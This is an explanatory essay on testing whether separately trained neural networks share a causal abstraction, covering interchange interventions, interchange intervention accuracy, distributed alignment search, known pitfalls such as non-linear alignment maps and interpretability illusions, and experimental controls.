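# Testing whether independently trained networks share the same causal abstraction

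## What it means for two networks to share a causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a framework for saying exactly when a simple algorithm describes what a neural network computes. A neural network is a program built from layers of small units called neurons, and its behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. Training starts the weights at random values and adjusts them until the network's answers on example data are good, but this doesn't show how the network gets those answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to explain how. Much of its work studies one network at a time, which leaves open whether an explanation that fits one network also fits another trained separately for the same job.

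Deciding whether two networks share an algorithm requires a definition of "the same algorithm" that is neither too strict nor too loose. Requiring identical weights would be too strict. As Li, Yosinski and colleagues pointed out in *Convergent Learning* (2015), shuffling the neurons within a layer, and their outgoing connections to match, produces a network with different weights and exactly the same behaviour. But most things can be computed in more than one way, so it would be too loose to require only identical answers. Causal abstraction is a standard between these two, based on what happens when an experimenter changes a value partway through the computation.

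### Two ways to add three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method with a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. One way to get the total is to store S = a + b and then output S + c (model H1). Another is to store T = b + c and then output a + T (model H2). H1 and H2 are high-level causal models, meaning small sets of named variables, with rules for how each depends on the others, proposed as descriptions of what a network computes.

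H1 and H2 give the same output on all 1,000 possible inputs, so ordinary testing cannot distinguish a network that works like H1 from one that works like H2. They differ only under intervention, which sets an intermediate variable to a value it would not otherwise have had. On the input (1,2,3), for example, H1 computes S = 3 and outputs 6. If we set S to 9, H1 outputs 12, even though a and b are still 1 and 2.

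It is convenient to take the forced value from a second run of the same model. The input under study is called the base, and the input that supplies the new value is called the source. Let the base be (1,2,3) and the source (4,5,7). In H1, the source gives S = 4 + 5 = 9, the base gives c = 3, and the output is 12. In H2, the source gives T = 5 + 7 = 12, the base gives a = 1, and the output is 13.

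To distinguish the two models, we need a source for which H1 and H2 predict different sums. If the source digits are a′, b′ and c′, H1 predicts a′ + b′ + c and H2 predicts a + b′ + c′, so the predictions are equal whenever a′ − a equals c′ − c. Geiger and colleagues used (4,5,6), for which both models predict 12. That was fine for their purpose, because they were testing only H1.

### The same swap inside a network

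Suppose two networks, N1 and N2, both add three digits a, b and c perfectly. Each has a middle layer of two neurons. In N1, one neuron's activity equals a + b and the other's equals c. In N2, the two activities equal a and b + c.

An interchange intervention runs a network on one input while replacing part of its activity with the activity that part had on another input. The experimenter runs N1 on the source (4,5,7) and records the first neuron's value, 9, then runs N1 on the base (1,2,3), overwrites the first neuron with 9, and lets the network finish. N1 outputs 12, as H1 predicts. Doing the same with the N2 neuron that carries b + c produces 13. So the swap produces different outputs from two networks that otherwise agree on every input.

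Neurons in a trained network aren't labeled as they are in this example, so the experimenter has to propose which part of the activity plays the role of which variable. The alignment map is the function that specifies this correspondence. For N1 the map is trivial because the first neuron is S. For N2 nothing in the middle layer can be S, because b and c have already merged there and no later step can separate them. A failed swap may therefore mean that the high-level model is wrong, or only that the experimenter tested the wrong part of the activity.

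Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the requirement in general form. Let τ translate a state of the network into values of the high-level variables, and let ω translate an intervention on the network into the matching intervention on the high-level model. A model H is a causal abstraction of a network N if, for every input x and every intervention i that has a high-level counterpart,

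$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big) = H_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same thing as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the model. Experiments usually check this only at the output, as with the 12 and the 13 above.

Probing, an older technique, does not test whether information inside a network affects its output. An experimenter trains a second, small model, called a probe, to read some quantity off the network's activity. Geiger and colleagues showed in their 2021 paper that a probe can succeed on information the network never uses. An interchange intervention, by contrast, changes the output only if later layers depend on what the experimenter has replaced.

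### Scoring many swaps

A single swap could produce the predicted output of 12 by luck, so experimenters run many. They then calculate interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the high-level causal model's prediction.

| Base input | Source input | H1's prediction (swap S) | H2's prediction (swap T) |
|---|---|---|---|
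| (1,2,3) | (4,5,7) | 12 | 13 |
| (1,2,3) | (4,5,6) | 12 | 12 |
| (2,0,5) | (3,3,1) | 11 | 6 |
| (7,1,4) | (0,6,2) | 10 | 15 |
| (5,5,0) | (5,8,0) | 13 | 13 |

N1 reproduces the H1 column in all five rows, so the IIA of H1 on N1 is 100%. We test H1 on N2 by aligning S with the neuron that carries b + c. N2 produces the H2 column, which matches the H1 column only in the second and fifth rows, so the IIA is 40%.

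The 40% score overstates how well H1 fits N2, because two of the five rows are coincidences of the kind described above, which are much rarer in general. Over all 1,000,000 pairs of base and source, the IIA of H1 on N2 under this alignment is 6.7%. If the neuron that carries a is aligned with S instead, the IIA is 10%, because the outputs then match only when b and b′ are equal. An IIA thus depends on which pairs the experimenter draws as well as on the network. It also has to be compared with the score from guessing, which is 50% on a task with two equally common answers.

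When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA becomes ordinary accuracy, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note. The measure applies unchanged to large language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama does arithmetic, computes it as the proportion of input pairs on which the network and the proposed algorithm agree after the swap.

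### When a variable is not in any one neuron

N1 is unrealistically tidy. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) gives the usual complaint about swapping whole neurons, which is that networks often spread a quantity over many overlapping directions of activity. A third adding network, N3, shows what goes wrong. Its two middle neurons carry mixtures of S and c:

$$h_1 = 0.8\,S - 0.6\,c, \qquad h_2 = 0.6\,S + 0.8\,c.$$

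The output layer computes 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals S + c, so N3 adds perfectly. Its neurons have values (0.6, 4.2) on the base input (1,2,3) and (3.0, 11.0) on the source input (4,5,7). N3 outputs 6.48 when the first neuron's base value is replaced with its source value, and 15.52 when only the second neuron's value is replaced. Under H1 the output should be 12, so H1 looks false on this evidence.

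The two neurons hold S and c in a coordinate system rotated by about 37 degrees. Rotating the activity back by that angle gives (3, 3) for the base and (9, 7) for the source, which are the values of S and c. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (9, 3), and rotating forward again gives (5.4, 7.8). When the network continues from this activity, it outputs 12.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, automates this. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, proposed it as a method that learns, by gradient descent, a rotation of a network's activity in which separate subspaces match separate high-level variables. (A subspace is a set of directions in the space of possible activities. Gradient descent is the step-by-step error reduction that also trains networks.) With one source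 input, the activity after the swap is

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\big(P_0 R\,h_{\text{base}} + P_1 R\,h_{\text{source}}\big).$$

Here R is the rotation, P₁ keeps only the subspace that corresponds to the high-level variable, and P₀ keeps everything else. The formula rotates both activities, takes the variable's subspace from the source and the remainder from the base, adds them, and rotates the sum back. Swapping several variables at once, each from its own source, requires a further term for each additional variable.

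To find R, the experimenter freezes both the network and the high-level model. The search then adjusts R over many swaps to reduce the gap between the network's outputs and the high-level model's predictions. The experimenter still has to choose the layer and the number of dimensions the variable may occupy. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS leaves the number of dimensions to a manual search.

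Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a three-layer network that takes four objects, w, x, y and z, as input and should output "true" if the pairs (w, x) and (y, z) are both equal or both unequal. A high-level model with two intermediate variables, one for whether w equals x and one for whether y equals z, reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer. For the same model, a brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 0.60. A rival model that stores only the identity of w and makes all the comparisons in the last step also solves the task perfectly, but its IIA never rose above 0.55 (chance is 0.5). This comparison parallels the one between H1 and H2, but on a network that learned its own weights.

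A rotation is one possible alignment map. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe the alignment map as any reversible function from a family that the experimenter picks. The family may include rotations, all invertible linear maps, or non-linear functions too. A richer family allows more alignments, including ones that mean little. Sutter and colleagues argue that, even with linear maps, matching a model under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description.

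### One model, several networks

In the experiment with the four objects, Geiger, Wu and colleagues varied the random seed of the search for the rotation but kept the network fixed, so their finding is about one network. Two or more networks share an abstraction when the same high-level causal model is a causal abstraction of each of them.

N1 and N3 share H1, but each has its own alignment map. N1's map is the identity and N3's is a 37-degree rotation, and no single neuron in N3 plays the same role as a neuron in N1. They still share H1 because the definition fixes the variables and their rules, but not where the variables are located in the network. N2 adds just as well but does not share H1. To test for a shared abstraction, an experimenter keeps the high-level model fixed, searches for a new alignment map in each network, and compares the resulting IIAs.

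Networks can share a causal abstraction trivially. A model with no intermediate variables, only the rule that the output is a + b + c, is a causal abstraction of N1, N2, N3 and any other network that adds correctly, because it requires only correct outputs. Sharing is more informative when the model includes intermediate variables that a network doesn't need in order to add correctly. Finding that all of these networks match H1 is also more informative if they have been shown to fail a rival model, H2.

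Other methods compare the networks directly, without a high-level model. In model stitching, for example, an experimenter feeds the translated activity of one network into the later layers of another to test whether the second network can use it. Such methods can show that two networks are alike without showing what either computes.

### How independent is "independently trained"?

Networks that differ only in their seed have the weakest kind of independence. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers of the same design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and varied only the random starting weights. The classifiers' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

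When networks trained from different seeds agree, their shared design may have forced the agreement. For example, an adding network that reads its digits one at a time from left to right and can remember only one number has to combine a and b before c arrives. Every seed would yield H1 because of the reading order, not because of anything about addition. Testing a second architecture, meaning a different arrangement of layers and connections, removes that explanation.

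A larger network can use methods that a smaller one cannot, so a match between a small network and a large one rules out more possible explanations. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, ranging from 85 million to 2.9 billion weights. They also note that if a small model and a large one work the same way on some task, researchers can study the small one and apply the explanation to the large one.

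The strongest kind of independence is different training data, since two networks trained on the same examples may have learned the same accidental patterns in them. Actual comparisons seldom vary one factor at a time. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in design and data as well as size, so a difference between the families has several possible causes. Even networks that differ in all four respects are usually trained by gradient descent on data that people collected.

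### Universality and the natural abstraction hypothesis

Universality is the conjecture that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that some part of the network's activity tracks, such as a curve at a certain angle, and a circuit is the part of a network's computation that produces its behaviour on a given task. Li and colleagues studied an early version of the question under the name "convergent learning". When they paired each neuron in one network with its closest counterpart in another, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3, so the networks shared some features and each also had its own. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the general claim: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had seen curve detectors in four vision architectures,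 and had found some low-level features both in networks trained on ImageNet and in networks trained on photographs of places, but they called their evidence anecdotal. If the claim holds, interpretability researchers can build up a catalogue of parts that recur across networks. If it fails, they must start over with each important model.

Most of the evidence since then concerns features. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scored how much the dimensions of one vision network recur in 162 trained ones. The average was 0.196 for trained networks and 0.030 for random noise. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) cites earlier work that found neurons with consistent meanings across separately trained copies of that language model. Olah and colleagues had already pointed out the weakness of evidence from correlation: a fur detector and a dog-body detector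 are different things, but they will be active on many of the same pictures. Testing for a shared abstraction provides evidence about circuits, the other half of the claim, because it tests what the later layers do with a quantity. Networks can also share an abstraction despite the differences expected between seeds. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that universality holds only up to a rotation, meaning that two seeds have the same features but in different directions. N1 and N3 are related by such a rotation, and fitting DAS separately to each network accounts for it.

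The natural abstraction hypothesis is the broader conjecture that many kinds of learner arrive at the same summaries of the world because of how the world is structured. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed it with examples from physics. A gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is all one needs to know about it to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Wentworth's version is that most physical systems allow such short summaries, that the summaries are the concepts people already use, and that many different kinds of learner converge on them. If all three claims were true, an AI system's internal concepts would tend to be ones that people can recognise and refer to, which would make its goals much easier to specify and check.

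Tests for shared abstractions bear on the third claim, convergence. A high-level variable such as S is a summary that keeps the sum of a and b but discards their individual values. Convergence predicts that learners with different seeds, designs and data will keep the same summary even when others would have worked as well. How far such agreement would support the whole hypothesis is a separate question. Addition is a poor test case because S and T are equally good for computing the sum of three digits. If a thousand separately trained adding networks all stored S, the first explanation to consider would be the order in which they read the digits.

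## What a passed test proves, in theory

An IIA near 100% on two networks doesn't by itself show that both compute their answers the way the high-level causal model does. The model may be so coarse that any competent network fits it, or the alignment map may be performing computation that the experimenter attributes to the network. A network can also fit several incompatible models at once, or respond to a swap through a pathway it never normally uses. Most real scores are below 100%, so two networks can both fit a model fairly well while departing from it on different inputs. Researchers have proposed fixes for all of these problems, but none is complete.

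### Coarse models fit too easily

A model with only inputs and an output fits every network that solves the task, and adding an intermediate variable doesn't always rule out many of them. For example, two networks might add four digits, a, b, c and d, in different ways. One computes a + b and c + d, then adds the two sums. The other computes a + b, adds c, and then adds d. A model with the single intermediate variable S = a + b, and the rule that the output is S + c + d, is a causal abstraction of both. The networks share the step that computes S but differ in every later step, and an IIA of 100% on each doesn't reveal that difference.

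Sometimes the intermediate variable is just the output. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, researchers trained GPT-2 Small to work out whether "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" is true, where each o is a comparison between two items in the input. They deliberately began with a causal model whose only variable was the answer. DAS found a near-perfect alignment for it at the final output position, where the network has already finished the computation. That score could not show how the network had reached its answer, because "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)" always gives the same answer, and a causal model with no other variables cannot distinguish the two formulas.

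A finer model can distinguish the two formulas. The paper also reports a near-perfect alignment for "o₁ and o₂" as a separate variable, which is a step in the first formula but not in the second. To find how much two networks share, an experimenter can keep adding variables to the model until it no longer fits one of them, then take the finest model that fits both.

### Any algorithm fits if the alignment map is free

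The definition of causal abstraction puts no limit on how complicated the alignment map may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, worked out what follows if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activity. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
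2. No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activity that leads to it.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

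The theorem covers only interchange interventions.

The adding network N2, which stores only a and b + c, fails the second condition. The inputs (1,2,3) and (1,3,2) produce identical activity in its middle layer. After a swap that sets S to 9, H1 predicts 12 for the first input and 11 for the second, but no map can produce both results from the same activity. Large networks rarely discard information this way. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring numerical rounding, transformers (the design behind most language models) almost surely meet the second condition when their weights are random.

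The proof builds the map one layer at a time. It first relabels the layer's activity so that each coordinate alone identifies the entire pattern. This is possible because only countably many patterns occur, and there are uncountably many real numbers to label them with. Since the network has lost no information about the input, each coordinate now determines the value of every variable in the algorithm. One coordinate can therefore represent S.

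Suppose the experimenter swaps that coordinate from a source run into a base run. In the resulting mixture, one label identifies the source and others identify the base. If no input produces this mixture, the relabelling has not yet fixed which activity it stands for, so the map's builder can choose. The labels are enough to work out what the algorithm would output after the swap. By the third condition, some activity makes the network give that output, so the builder maps the mixture to it. Uncountably many activities would do, so none has to be used twice and the map stays reversible. The rest of the network then runs as normal and produces the predicted answer.

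In this construction the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer. If such maps are allowed, any two networks that meet the conditions share both H1 and H2.

A proof that a map exists doesn't guarantee that a search will find it, so Sutter and colleagues searched for one. Their task was indirect object identification. A sentence introduces two people, for example Juana and Kristi, and continues with "Kristi gave it to", and the language model should supply "Juana". The high-level model had one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The alignment map was itself a reversible neural network, which they trained on a million interventions.

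The map reached near-perfect IIA on Pythia models of every size with random weights. An eight-layer version also fitted the largest model at every stage of training, although that model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. A linear map fitted almost perfectly only once training was complete. The theorem does not cover the untrained models, because they fail the fifth condition. The most likely explanation for their scores is that the alignment map had learned the task itself.

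### Which maps to allow

The obvious fix is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. The best evidence that this helps comes from networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to use known algorithms. The task presents three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the first and second pairs both match or the second and third pairs both match. The And-Or-And program computes these two conditions and joins them with "or". The And-Or program checks whether the second pair matches and whether at least one of the other pairs does. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the variables of And-Or-And and another to store those of And-Or. Both networks were more than 99.9% accurate. The table gives the approximate IIAs in the layer trained to hold the variables.

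| Network | And-Or-And, linear map | And-Or, linear map | Either program, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to use And-Or-And | 1.0 | 0.75 | close to 1.0 |
| Trained to use And-Or | 0.65 | 1.0 | close to 1.0 |

With linear maps, the test correctly finds that the two networks use different programs. With non-linear maps, it finds that they share both.

However, a test restricted to linear maps will report a difference between two networks that compute alike if one stores a variable linearly and the other stores it in a curved or tangled form. Small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, are known to store sequences non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, know of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, but that may be partly because most of the work they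 survey assumes linear maps. Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* found some that fit two rival programs at once. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in the map.

Another repair is to test the map on inputs that differ in kind from those used to fit it. The main Pythia experiment used new sentences for testing but reused the same names, and this did not expose the non-linear map's false fit to the untrained 410-million-weight model. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for fitting and testing, the non-linear map no longer fitted the untrained model. It still fitted the trained model perfectly, and a linear map fitted that model reasonably well.

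The untrained model is a useful control. An experimenter can run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the scores. The trained Pythia model's IIA under the non-linear map would have looked like a discovery if it had been reported alone. But the model with random weights got the same score, so the result is no evidence about what training produced.

Geiger, Harding and Icard reply to the theorem by distinguishing between the claim that a network implements an algorithm and the claim that the algorithm explains the network. In an old philosophical dispute, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any program. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as a stronger version of that argument, and they accept it. Even an elaborate map lets the experimenter control the network in terms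 of the high-level model, and they are content to call that implementation.

Geiger and colleagues deny that every implementation is a good explanation. People usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases they haven't examined, including after further training. Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces have the same relation (same or different). If she has learned the general algorithm, she should also be able to do this with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, the algorithm never described her ability. They cite work by Huang and others on language models, where variables located with linear maps helped to predict behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as one that gave a price in a different currency.

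This seems the right standard for shared abstractions too. A model that two networks share should predict how both respond to swaps on inputs not used to fit either map. But the reply is too optimistic about how hard false fits are to find. Geiger and colleagues write that the elaborate maps proved strikingly hard to find and that reversible neural networks could not learn them, yet most of Sutter and colleagues' searches succeeded. The clear exception was a model of the four-object equality task that stores the identity of the first object. It stayed near 50% under every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map with too little capacity.

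### One small network, thousands of explanations

The theorem does not determine how many algorithms fit a network when the maps are simple. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted them in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

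They searched in two directions. First, they started from the network, ran every possible circuit by itself, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' behaviour, and found 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in all. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons that could act as the intermediate gates. They found 159 assignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

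As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment.

Many of these explanations pose no problem for testing whether networks share an abstraction. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, but location doesn't matter for a shared abstraction. The problem is that two different algorithms also both fitted perfectly. If two networks each fit programs P and Q, they do share P, but the test has not shown that either uses P rather than Q. If one network fits both programs and the other fits only P, a report that mentions only P leaves out a difference between them. Experimenters should therefore publish the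 rival programs' scores, and some researchers go further and define equivalence between networks by their whole sets of implementations.

XOR is also an unusually weak test. Without noise it has four inputs, and so only 16 pairs of base and source, which gives a wrong algorithm few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues found some evidence that harder tasks allow fewer explanations. When they trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, but didn't clearly change beyond that. The problem remained when they trained a larger network on realistic data, to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They found 3,209 circuits in its last few small layers that could each do those layers' job. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out either. Nobody can run this kind of count on a language model, so how far the problem extends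 there is unknown.

### Swaps that work through an unused route

Even a rotation can fit a model for the wrong reason. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued that swapping a subspace can create an "interpretability illusion". In Sutter and colleagues' summary, the swap changes the output by activating a parallel pathway rather than by controlling the quantity the experimenter had in mind.

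A fourth adding network, N4, shows how this could mislead a comparison. Its four middle neurons carry a, b + c, b and 0, and its output is

$$h_1 + h_2 + 2h_4.$$

The output ignores the third neuron, and the fourth is always 0, so N4 computes a + (b + c). It works like H2 and never adds a to b. Now let DAS look for S along the direction v = (1, 0, 1, 1). Swapping the part of the activity that lies along v gives

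$$h^{*} = h_{\text{base}} + \frac{v\cdot(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}})}{v\cdot v}\,v.$$

On the base (1,2,3) the neurons hold (1, 5, 2, 0), and on the source (4,5,7) they hold (4, 12, 5, 0). The swap produces (3, 5, 4, 2), and the output is 3 + 5 + 4 = 12, as H1 predicts. The output matches H1's prediction for every pair of inputs, so H1 has an IIA of 100% on a network that was built to work like H2.

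The false fit needs both idle neurons. The third supplies information about b that no later step uses, and the fourth supplies a connection to the output that the network never uses. If the experimenter holds the fourth neuron at 0 during the swap, the output is 8 and the fit disappears. But an experimenter who looked only at IIA would conclude that N4 shares H1 with N1, which does add a and b first.

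Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who include some of the inventors of DAS, replied to Makelov, Lange and Nanda in 2024. They argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that what counts as an illusion depends on how one defines causation. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group also pointed out that an explanation found by DAS still lets people predict and manipulate the network. That is a fair defence if the goal is control, because the swap in N4 changes the output exactly as a change in S should. It is less useful for comparing two networks, because the aim there is to find out which quantities each one uses when nobody intervenes.

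A more direct repair is to intervene on the parts of the network that the high-level model leaves out. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a perfect IIA leaves the intermediate variables unchecked. The researchers assembled ten simulated systems with agreed explanations, broke each explanation on purpose, and tested whether more than thirty metrics could tell the valid versions from the broken ones. Only causal metrics that also tested the variables omitted from the explanation did so reliably. The paper's own metric, the Causal Abstraction Error, includes such a test and measures the mismatch between system and model over a sample of interventions. It passed on all ten systems and could reach a stable value with as few as 30 sampled interventions.

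The same idea exposes N4, whose second neuron lies entirely outside the direction v. Swapping only that neuron's value from (4,5,7) into (1,2,3) gives 13, as H2 predicts. H1 can give only 6, 10, 12 or 16 from these two inputs, depending on whether S and c come from the base or the source.

### When the fit is partial

Suppose two networks each match H on 90% of the same interventions. Each departs from H on 10% of them, so the interventions on which at least one network departs make up at most 20%. On the other 80% or more, both networks give the output that H predicts, and therefore the same output as each other. In general, if the two IIAs are p and q, the networks must agree on a share of at least

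$$p + q - 1.$$

The true figure may be anywhere from 80%, if the networks fail on entirely different interventions, to 100%, if they fail on the same ones and give the same wrong answers. The 100% case would suggest that they share some algorithm other than H. An experimenter who has both networks should therefore compare their outputs directly.

The guarantee weakens quickly as scores fall. Two networks with IIAs of 75% are guaranteed to agree on only half of the interventions, which is the rate expected from coin flips on a yes-or-no task. The guarantee also weakens as more networks are compared. With ten networks at 90% each, there may be no intervention on which all ten match H.

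High agreement also has limits. The remaining fifth of the interventions might be scattered noise, or might contain every example of one kind of input that the networks process differently. The bound doesn't rule out false fits either. N1 and N4, for example, agree on 100% of the swaps of S, although only one of them computes S.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* describes a way to find the inputs on which a partial fit fails. For each pair of inputs, the method checks whether swaps in both directions give the predicted result. It then collects a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs pass, and trains a classifier to recognise new members of that group. In the GPT-2 example, the answer variable also had an IIA of about 0.78 at an earlier position in the text. The inputs that fitted were mostly those for which "o₁ and o₂" was false, so the answer was o₃. A feature that tracks only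 o₃ can be mistaken for the answer variable on those inputs.

Researchers used the method on Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, and found a similar split on questions about a list of ten short statements, such as who filled a cup with what. They tested the hypothesis that the model looks up an answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions. The hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one, and poorly for the six in between. The same procedure could show whether two networks with equal IIAs fit the causal model on the same inputs. If they don't, the equal scores are a coincidence.

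Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, since an experimenter can run only some of the possible swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies standard statistical bounds to scores of this kind. If the experimenter fixes the number of swaps, n, in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured IIA is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, that is 4.3 percentage points. Two measured IIAs of 90% could then both really be about 86%, and the guaranteed agreement would drop from 80% to about 71%.

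The formula doesn't hold if the experimenter watches the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee gives a wider bound for that case, which comes to 9.5 points at 1,000 swaps. He also gives a more elaborate bound that adapts to how much the scores vary, and it needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in his experiments. Picking the best of many candidates requires another correction, such as dividing δ by the number of candidates. This matters for DAS because an experimenter who tries every layer and reports the best one will tend to overstate the fit.

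The choice of swaps can matter far more than their number. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a simplified version of a digit-recognition network kept 256 of the 512 neurons in a layer. It matched the original network 99.0% of the time when each of those neurons had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. So IIAs from two networks are comparable only if the experimenter drew the swaps in the same way for both. Asiaee also stresses that the bounds concern only how well a score has been estimated, so they cannot show that the high-level model has captured the right causal structure.

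### Controls for a test on two networks

These results suggest that an experimenter who wants to claim that two networks share an abstraction should choose the high-level model, the family of alignment maps and the method for sampling swaps before starting, and use the same choices for both networks.

| Control | Result that would weaken the claim |
|---|---|
| Restrict the alignment map, for example to rotations | One network fits only with a more flexible map |
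| Test a rival model with the same inputs and outputs | The rival fits either network about as well |
| Repeat the search on untrained copies | The untrained copies score nearly as high |
| Hold out a kind of input, such as a set of names | The fit disappears on the held-out kind |
| Intervene outside the aligned subspace | The output changes in a way the model cannot produce |
| Split the inputs by where the fit holds | The two networks fit on different inputs |
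| Put confidence bounds on both IIAs | The guaranteed agreement is no better than chance |

With two networks and two candidate models, the rival and untrained controls alone bring the total to eight alignment map searches per layer.

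## Counting networks tested against the same candidate programs

The most direct way to look for a shared abstraction is to write several high-level causal models that would each solve a task, then test each model on every network. Geiger and colleagues made an early attempt in the 2021 paper that introduced the method. They used natural language inference, in which a network decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences came from a template with many quantifiers and negations. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

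Geiger and colleagues' high-level model was a tree of logical comparisons. It relates each word in one sentence to the matching word in the other, then relates the phrases those words form, and so on up to the whole sentences. They tested one node of the tree at a time, as the only intermediate variable, in two networks. One was BERT, a Google language model already trained on a large amount of text. The other, trained from scratch, was an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, an older design that reads its input in order. Each node's score was the size of the largest group, out of 1,000 examples, within which every swap gave the predicted result. For almost all nodes, this group was sizeable in BERT and much smaller in the LSTM.

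That difference is weak evidence about whether networks that solve a task solve it in the same way, because only BERT solved this one. BERT labelled 88.5% of new examples correctly, while the LSTM labelled only 46.3% correctly, despite reaching 99.4% on its training examples. The training data also included labelled pairs of phrases for every node, which pushed both networks towards the tree. Without those labels, BERT's accuracy fell to 54.5%.

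### Repeating a quantity

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, compared only networks with at least 99% accuracy on their task. The task comes from psychology research on number in people whose language has no number words. The network reads a row of demonstration tokens (D) and then a trigger token (T). It must produce one response token (R) for each demonstration token, followed by an end marker. After D D D T, the correct continuation is R R R and the end marker.

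The number itself never appears in the data. The networks learned only to predict the next token, on quantities from 1 to 20, with 4, 9, 14 and 17 held back for testing. There were three main versions of the task:

- In the multi-object task, the demonstration tokens are a random mixture of three kinds, and the response token is different from all of them.
- In the single-object task, there is one kind of demonstration token and a different response token.
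- In the same-object task, a single kind of token serves for both demonstration and response.

Two of the three designs, the LSTM and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), are recurrent networks. They carry a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each token to the next, and anything they use from earlier in the sequence has to be in that state. The third design, a small two-layer transformer, has no such bottleneck because attention lets each position draw directly on all the earlier ones. Each condition had five or six seeds, depending on the version of the paper.

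### Three programs

The candidate programs all give correct answers, but they store different things along the way.

**Up-Down** keeps one number, Count, and a Phase variable that records whether the trigger has appeared. Each demonstration token adds 1 to Count and each response token subtracts 1. The program stops when Count is 0 in the response phase.

**Up-Up** keeps Phase and two counts. Demonstration tokens increase Demo Count, and response tokens increase Resp Count. The program stops when the two counts are equal.

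**Context-Distributed** rereads the whole sequence at every step instead of keeping a running total. In its most specific form, it assigns +1 to each demonstration token and −1 to each response token. It stops when these values sum to 0 in the response phase.

| Token read | Up-Down: Count | Up-Up: Demo Count, Resp Count | Context-Distributed: value of this token |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1, 0 | +1 |
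| D | 2 | 2, 0 | +1 |
| D | 3 | 3, 0 | +1 |
| T | 3 | 3, 0 | 0 |
| R | 2 | 3, 1 | −1 |
| R | 1 | 3, 2 | −1 |
| R | 0, stop | 3, 3, stop | −1, total 0, stop |

Swaps can distinguish Up-Down from Up-Up. For example, suppose the base run stops after D D D T R, with two responses still to come. The source run has five demonstration tokens, the trigger and two responses, so its Count is 3, its Demo Count is 5 and its Resp Count is 2. Moving Count into the base run should produce three more responses. Moving Demo Count should produce four (5 − 1), and moving Resp Count only one (3 − 2).

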